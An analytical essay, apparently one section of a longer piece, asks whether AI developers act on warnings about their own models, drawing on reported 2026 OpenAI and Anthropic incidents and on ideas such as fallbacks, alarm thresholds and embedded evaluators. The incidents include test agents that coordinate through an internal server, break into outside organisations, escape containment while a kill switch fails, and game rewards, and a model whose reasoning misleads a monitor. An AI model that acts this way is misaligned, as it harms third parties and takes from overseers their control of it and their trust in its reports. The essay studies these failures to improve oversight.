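An AI developer can read a record of what its system did, which is better evidence than the rumours, informants and mood in foreign capitals that Germany had to judge its allies by. But in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that such evidence would convince a developer to do either. People at the company could argue that the behaviour had an innocent explanation, and that giving up a valuable model would only let less careful rivals get ahead.

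In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies use their own models for research and compete with each other, so these incidents are the nearest real cases to a faction with a suspect AI ally. They are an imperfect test of Shlegeris's prediction, because he was thinking of an AI that schemes against its developer, and these agents seem to have been trying to pass tests.

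### What OpenAI saw before the attack

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete because the files were online and it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, other agents were leaving each other notes on the server within a week, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and getting online without permission.

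A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found agents using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the server down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

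Dependence is a poor explanation for the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI could have stopped one test and run it again later with very little loss. The failure was partly Type A, because the warning never properly reached the leaders responsible for incident response. In early July, they either didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance. The on-call staff resemble the lieutenant at Pearl Harbor who told the radar operators to disregard the approaching planes.

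We know little about what the staff were thinking. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, another research group that evaluates AI systems, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alarm of 27 June and most of the decision to resume testing.

### From discovery to shutdown

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently looking for material to help them with the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.

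OpenAI traced a new alarm on 19 July to its own agents. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that the agents had attacked Hugging Face when it asked the company to cancel credentials they had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. This was a week after the break-in and about eight weeks after the internal team first saw an agent get online.

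OpenAI then acted quickly, stopping the test and cutting off most of the research environment's network access on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It still found another version running on its own computers on 29 July, nine days after stopping the test. That delay makes the Pentagon's 220 days a little less surprising.

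Shlegeris had doubted that a developer would stop using a model in this situation, but OpenAI shut down one of the two models involved in the attack. That model was a prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI kept selling the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is what we would expect if dependence made OpenAI reluctant to cut off a model, since customers were using Sol but not the prototype. But it could also be because the prototype did most of the damage, or because the customer version of Sol had safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. They masked a real problem, though, since Sol without them went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs in a later test based on the incident, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

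### The first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Straight after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, though it restored restricted code execution fairly quickly. Its largest planned training run didn't restart until 28 August, 39 days after the first containment measures. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products were going ahead by 18 August, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

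The attack was only one reason for the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company would want to restrict access to a model that good at hacking even if it trusted the model completely, because criminals might steal or misuse it. So OpenAI gave up less because of its agents' behaviour than the length of the pause suggests.

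OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The lasting expense is monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. In the running example, the faction lost 15% of the value of the ally's help by restricting it. The monitoring figure suggests that this invented number was not absurd, although computing is only part of what a model's work is worth.

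In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it discovered its part in the attack. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra had attacked none of the forbidden targets in the test that Sol failed. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had prepared Astra with the July incident in mind, so the test is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody has anticipated.

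### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. An AI model monitoring the training detected the breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models for 11 days and stopped running them internally, at least for work that involved tools. The escape was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face but drew a broader response. This is the best example so far of a developer temporarily giving up work its strongest models were doing.

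In its incident report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another, they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. OpenAI may therefore have had more than one reason to pause, or to announce the pause.

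Before resuming model training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, OpenAI barred its models from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. Some escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

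By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that can stop a job within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the frontier research models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Control Room greatly shortens the delay between deciding to switch a model off and doing it, but not the time needed to replace the model's work.

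OpenAI was slower to tell some of the organisations affected. It learned in August of a breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but didn't report it to Australia until 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Legal caution, embarrassment or a slow investigation might explain the Medicare delay. Dependence on the model doesn't explain it, because a company can notify a victim without switching anything off.

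### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found three break-ins, the earliest from April, and reported them on 30 July. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had given no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. In August, the company found a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

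Nobody at Anthropic had seen these warnings, so its reliance on Claude can't have stopped anyone from acting on them. Once the company knew, it stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August both sets of evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for manual review.

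Anthropic paused only particular training exercises and kept using the models. That is consistent with its position on 14 August, when it had argued that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic was also too lenient in its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later found that Claude had explained away considerable evidence that they were real. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. When researchers replayed the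 episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Shlegeris had expected people to look for an innocent explanation. But Anthropic publicly corrected its account, and said that in trying to disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic's investigation depended heavily on AI. An AI-run search missed the records that contained the January break-in. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. As far as Anthropic can tell, Mythos 5 never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so a model can evidently mislead the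 system checking it without trying to.

Anthropic had taken more expensive steps before any of this was public. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. It had weaker evidence then than in July, and no scandal was forcing it to act.

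Not every warning that spring got such a response. Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. This was a small failure to act on warnings, and overwork could explain it just as well as reluctance to lose the exercises.

### How much the companies rely on their models

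By August, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the figure for May at more than 80%. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company also rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.)

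These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much Anthropic would lose without it. Anthropic also reported that AI help had not yet made its research twice as fast. If that's right, losing all AI help would cut the pace of research by less than half, because people could do much of the work more slowly. Returning to an older model would slow research even less. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has far more at stake, because its older systems speed up research twentyfold even after it replaces Agent-4.

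Growing reliance hasn't stopped Anthropic from recognising the risk in general terms. In the same August report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change is small, but it is some evidence against the idea that a company will dismiss a danger as it comes to need the system more. On the other hand, the 26% figure is for August, when some of the higher-risk training was on hold. Anthropic was giving Claude a growing share of its research, whatever it learned from the break-ins.

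Both companies had decent fallbacks. When OpenAI shut down its prototype, it still had Sol, and Anthropic could keep using its released models while it paused training on new ones. So neither case shows what a developer would do without a fallback. Each company may also have fallen less far behind the other than it feared, because both paused some training that summer. But neither had announced its pause when the other was deciding, so neither could count on the other pausing too.

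### Real costs or token pauses

| Warning | Time before action | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alarm on 27 June | No stop | Nothing | The test and the message board |
| OpenAI, server outage on 4 July | One day | The server, and cyber evaluations until 7 July | The models involved |
| OpenAI, alarm on 19 July | About one day | The test, the prototype, some training for two weeks, the largest run until 28 August | Customer products and, after the two weeks, some smaller training runs |
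| OpenAI, escape on 20 September | Same day | Reinforcement learning and internal work with tools on frontier models, for 11 days | Customer products, apparently |
| Anthropic, break-ins in January and April | About seven and three months to discover | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Released models and internal use |

One can read this record as evidence that developers will accept real setbacks. OpenAI delayed its largest training run by weeks during a race, shut down a capable model, and in September stopped much of its internal work within a day. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

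A less flattering reading is that the developers acted only briefly and kept using what they needed most. They mainly paused training, which delays future models, and mostly kept running the models that were already earning money or doing research. OpenAI made its biggest changes only after another company announced the attack, and Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI admitted to one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the delay was only weeks.

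Competition was a serious obstacle, as Shlegeris expected. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter acknowledging that no company or country could easily slow down alone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

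The fairer reading depends on what response the warnings justified. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. If these accounts are complete, the right response was better containment and monitoring and fewer impossible tasks, which is largely what the companies did. The incidents would justify a complete cut-off only if they made it fairly likely that the models would act against the company during ordinary work, and they don't establish that.

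OpenAI's agents are harder to excuse than Claude because they did coordinate and took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* objects to dismissing all this as an engineering failure. It calls the 19 July attack, in which agents running on a more capable Astra-class model hacked OpenAI's internal systems, much scarier than the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that will break into its developer's systems to finish a test might do the same for some other goal, which is a good reason to restrict such a model quickly, even if nobody can show that it has aims of its own.

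The response fell short most clearly before the attack. OpenAI had evidence from late May that agents were getting out, and it would have lost very little by stopping the test. The companies' later pauses were only partial, but the evidence of disloyalty was also incomplete, and it's hard to say how much more they should have given up.

The two companies may face a more difficult decision about unreleased models that reportedly outperform anything on the market but are harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays this account from Axios, which spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. One option under discussion is to keep such models in-house. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the developers would rely on their least controllable systems for their own research,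 with only weaker models to replace them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risk.

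## Fallbacks and commitments made in advance

An AI developer, an army or a government can do little to improve a weak fallback during an emergency, but it can do more beforehand.

James Wirtz, writing for Centrum Balticum, argues that accurate information usually exists before a surprise, and that the breakdown occurs between the analysts and the people who have to act. He wants them to agree in advance on who will receive, recognise and act on a warning. Before Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington and on Oahu all had assessments, but each seemed to think that somebody else understood the whole situation and would respond.

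Wirtz also points out that a strategy will fail if it needs weeks of warning and analysts can provide only days. If a replacement for an AI ally takes seven months to install, as the Pentagon's did, a week's warning that the ally will defect is far too short for an orderly switch.

### Trying out a replacement

Suppose an army uses an AI to plan its supply convoys. Every Friday, the army could hand the job to an older model, another company's model or a team of trained officers. If the Friday convoys deliver three quarters as much as those on other days, the army knows roughly what share of the work its fallback can do. Somebody other than the AI ally should count the deliveries, since the ally could protect itself by understating how much the fallback delivered.

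A tested replacement mainly affects the decision to act, because the army would lose less by cutting off its ally. It may also help leaders believe a warning, if Janis and Mann were right that people face bad news more readily when they have hope of a better option. An untested replacement helps less with both, since leaders who want to keep the ally can easily say the replacement wouldn't work.

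Fridays may be too easy, though, because the officers know the AI will be back on Saturday and may be using plans it made on Thursday. A harder rehearsal would switch the AI off for a week without notice. This would mostly help with execution, by revealing things nobody had listed, such as the version of OpenAI's suspect model that was still running nine days after the company began containing it. Regular rehearsals would also make it harder for the AI to recognise a real shutdown in advance.

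Rehearsing a response doesn't help if leaders don't believe the warning. General Short ordered a full alert in Hawaii in July 1941, so his troops had practised one, but he didn't order another in December because he wasn't expecting an air raid.

### Exit strategies at European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 28, which the legal website Springlex (2022) reproduces, the strategy must allow for the supplier's failure. The Dutch financial regulator AFM also mentions a decline in quality and an early end to the contract. Firms also need a written exit plan for each such contract, according to Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*.

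RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes the practical test as whether a firm can switch away from a supplier without interrupting the function for longer than the firm can tolerate. The law doesn't set one deadline for doing this. An army could apply the same test to its convoys. If its soldiers carry three days of food, the fallback has to be working within three days.

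There is little good evidence on whether the banks' plans work. Orbiq reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit strategies that were "overly generic and untested". RegTech Analyst likewise says many firms can't show that their services would survive a switch, often because the lawyers finish early and leave the operations staff with an unworkable timetable. People who offer help with compliance have a reason to find fault with existing plans, so these claims need support from the inspectors' findings. They are still plausible, because writing a plan takes much less effort than practising it. A better test would compare how banks with and without rehearsed plans fared when they had to drop a critical supplier in a hurry.

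DORA also requires contracts to provide for a transition. That suits a supplier that is going out of business, but if an AI might be passing convoy routes to the enemy, it would be dangerous to keep it running during a long handover. For that case, the army needs a plan to shut down the old system immediately.

### Deciding what evidence is enough

Before they have any reason to suspect their AI, leaders can also agree on what they will do at each level of evidence against it. Their need for the AI should then have less influence on their judgement, because they would be setting the standard before following it required them to give anything up.

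A faction in the running example, which starts with a 5% chance of defection, could agree on the following plan.

| What the monitors report | Probability of defection | Best response with no fallback | Best response with a 75% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.6% | Carry on | Carry on |
| One alarm | 32% | Narrow permissions | Cut off |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | Narrow permissions | Cut off |
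| Three independent alarms | 97% | Cut off | Cut off |

It is easier to count alarms than to agree on a probability, so a usable plan would name the alarms and specify which ones count as independent. Otherwise, leaders who want to keep the AI will argue about independence once the alarms occur. Someone should also have the narrower permissions ready to apply. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is similar in that uncertainty is a reason to pause rather than to continue.

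Plans can go out of date. If a war doubled the value of the ally's help, the faction with no fallback would lose 84 by cutting the ally off and prevent only 80 in harm, so it should scrap the last row of its plan. Leaders therefore need a way to change the thresholds. They could require written reasons and the consent of somebody who doesn't use the AI, so that changing the plan is at least harder than ignoring it.

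AI developers have mostly not published such plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found that they generally didn't specify when the company would pause development. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response.

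In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, graded five developers on their public plans for containing a model that resists human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says the grades covered six practices, including monitoring a model's internal use and suspending it after a rise in suspicious behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5. Google and xAI came next, and Anthropic and Meta came last.

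OpenAI earned its score largely because it had stopped work after real incidents and described what had to happen before restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan for the next incident. OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and has used it.

Because Guidelight used only public documents, a company with an excellent private plan could still get a poor grade. Companies may have reasons not to publish their plans. Scott's newsletter *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* cites a lawyer's remark to TechCrunch that a company could face a deceptive marketing claim if it breaks a very specific promise. A published plan might also end up in the training data of the model it is meant to contain. But neither reason stops a company from showing the plan to an outsider under a confidentiality agreement.

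### Evaluators inside the companies

A plan should preferably be applied by someone who would lose little if the AI were removed. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

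Outsiders had usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a company can also check whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. If any had been working at OpenAI in June, they might have questioned the decision to let the hacking test continue.

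Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October announced that a team from METR had started work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or, normally, the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only material in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

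OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assessors are credible partners but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment than Altman's promise.

There has already been a dispute over how freely staff may talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its sensitive-information rules. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the firings, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to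 speak, and evaluators will learn less if employees think talking to them could get them fired.

Accenture's independence is also doubtful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A finding that Claude was unsafe to use could damage Accenture's own business. Accenture may still do honest work, but a dependent faction needs an evaluator with no stake in the result.

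METR looks better placed to be impartial, but its team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners.

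These arrangements mainly affect whether a company believes a warning, because it will find a warning that outsiders can publish harder to explain away. The reported terms don't give METR the power to stop a model. Publicity can still influence the company's decision, as it seems to have done when Hugging Face announced the July attack, but it works slowly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

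### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A promise to stop is most useful if it holds when stopping would mean a serious loss. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

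There is a reasonable argument for this condition. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the pause will have made nobody safer. The faction should therefore consider what it would lose to its rival when it sets its threshold for acting. A pledge that ignores this loss may commit the faction to a pause that does more harm than good.

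But the condition cancels the pledge exactly when a dependent faction would need it. OpenBrain, with a rival two months behind, could have used the same clause to justify keeping Agent-4. The response should depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the lead, because a 90% chance of defection can justify a step that a 20% chance doesn't. A company could instead promise to take some limited steps, such as narrowing a model's permissions, whatever its competitors do, and make only a full pause depend on its lead.

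In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes these as promises to pause unilaterally. Because four competitors all backed away from the same kind of promise, the pressure they share is a likelier cause than the character of any one company. Anthropic still ranked first in the index, with a C+.

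The companies behaved better that year than they had promised to. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer, after it had dropped the pledge, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But a short, partial pause doesn't show what a company would do if it had to go months without a model it badly needed.

A voluntary pledge is weak because the company that made it can rewrite it. Banks can't rewrite DORA when an exit strategy becomes inconvenient, but they can comply with it badly, if the reports of generic plans are right. A faction that wants its commitments to last would do better to give an outsider some power to enforce them and to make them easy enough to keep, which a good fallback helps it do.

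### Could a fallback make things worse?

A second AI may have the same fault as the first. After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in July 2026, a customer who switched from one company to the other might not have escaped the problem. Suppose that, if the ally is defecting, the fallback has an even chance of doing the harm that removing the ally was meant to prevent. Cutting off the ally would then prevent an average of 40 in harm instead of 80, and the threshold for the faction with the 75% fallback would double to 35%. If the chance of a shared fault were above about two thirds, the fallback would no longer lower the threshold.

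Using a second AI from a different developer probably reduces this risk, and trained people avoid it, though they work more slowly. A faction could split the work, giving the second AI the routine jobs and people the jobs where a defector could do the most damage. It should also keep the fallback from working closely with the ally, in case one starts to protect the other.

Another objection is that a fallback uses money, staff and computing power that could have gone into beating the rival. In the running example, it saves only 1.6 units on average at a 5% risk of defection. But a faction can also lose its AI through an outage or, as the Pentagon did, a contract dispute. If the chance of that is 10%, a fallback that covers work worth 30 units saves another 3 on average. The total of 4.6 is more than 11% of the value of the ally's help. That might not justify a second staff of planners, but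 it could easily justify keeping an older model and testing it every week.

Leaders with a fallback may also take more risks with their AI because they think they can always switch it off. Giving the AI more work is much less dangerous than giving it faster access. In the example, more work would have to raise the harm from a defecting ally from 100 to about 217 to wipe out the fallback's benefit. But if faster access let the AI do 60% of its harm before anyone cut it off, instead of 20%, one alarm would no longer justify cutting it off, and the fallback would have no benefit after that alarm. Leaders should therefore judge new permissions by how quickly the AI could misuse them, whether or not they have a replacement ready.

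The hardest objection to assess is that an AI might notice the fallback and defect sooner. An AI that plans ahead could reason that it should act before its users can do without it. But the fallback could also deter defection, because it makes the threat of removal more credible, as Blankenship argued about great powers, and leaves the AI less able to extract concessions from its users.

Timing probably determines which effect is stronger. A disloyal AI has less to gain by waiting or bargaining once a fallback is finished, but while the fallback is being built, the AI has a reason to act before it is ready. A faction would therefore do best to set up the fallback before the AI has much power, and to maintain one routinely for every system so that having it doesn't signal suspicion. A faction whose AI handles its purchasing would struggle to buy a replacement in secret anyway.

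The little available evidence is mildly reassuring. Given clear instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a shutdown even when it expected a newer model to replace it, and nobody reported that Claude resisted its replacement at the Pentagon. But neither system had shown signs of wanting to defect, and an AI that wanted to defect might respond to a fallback quite differently.
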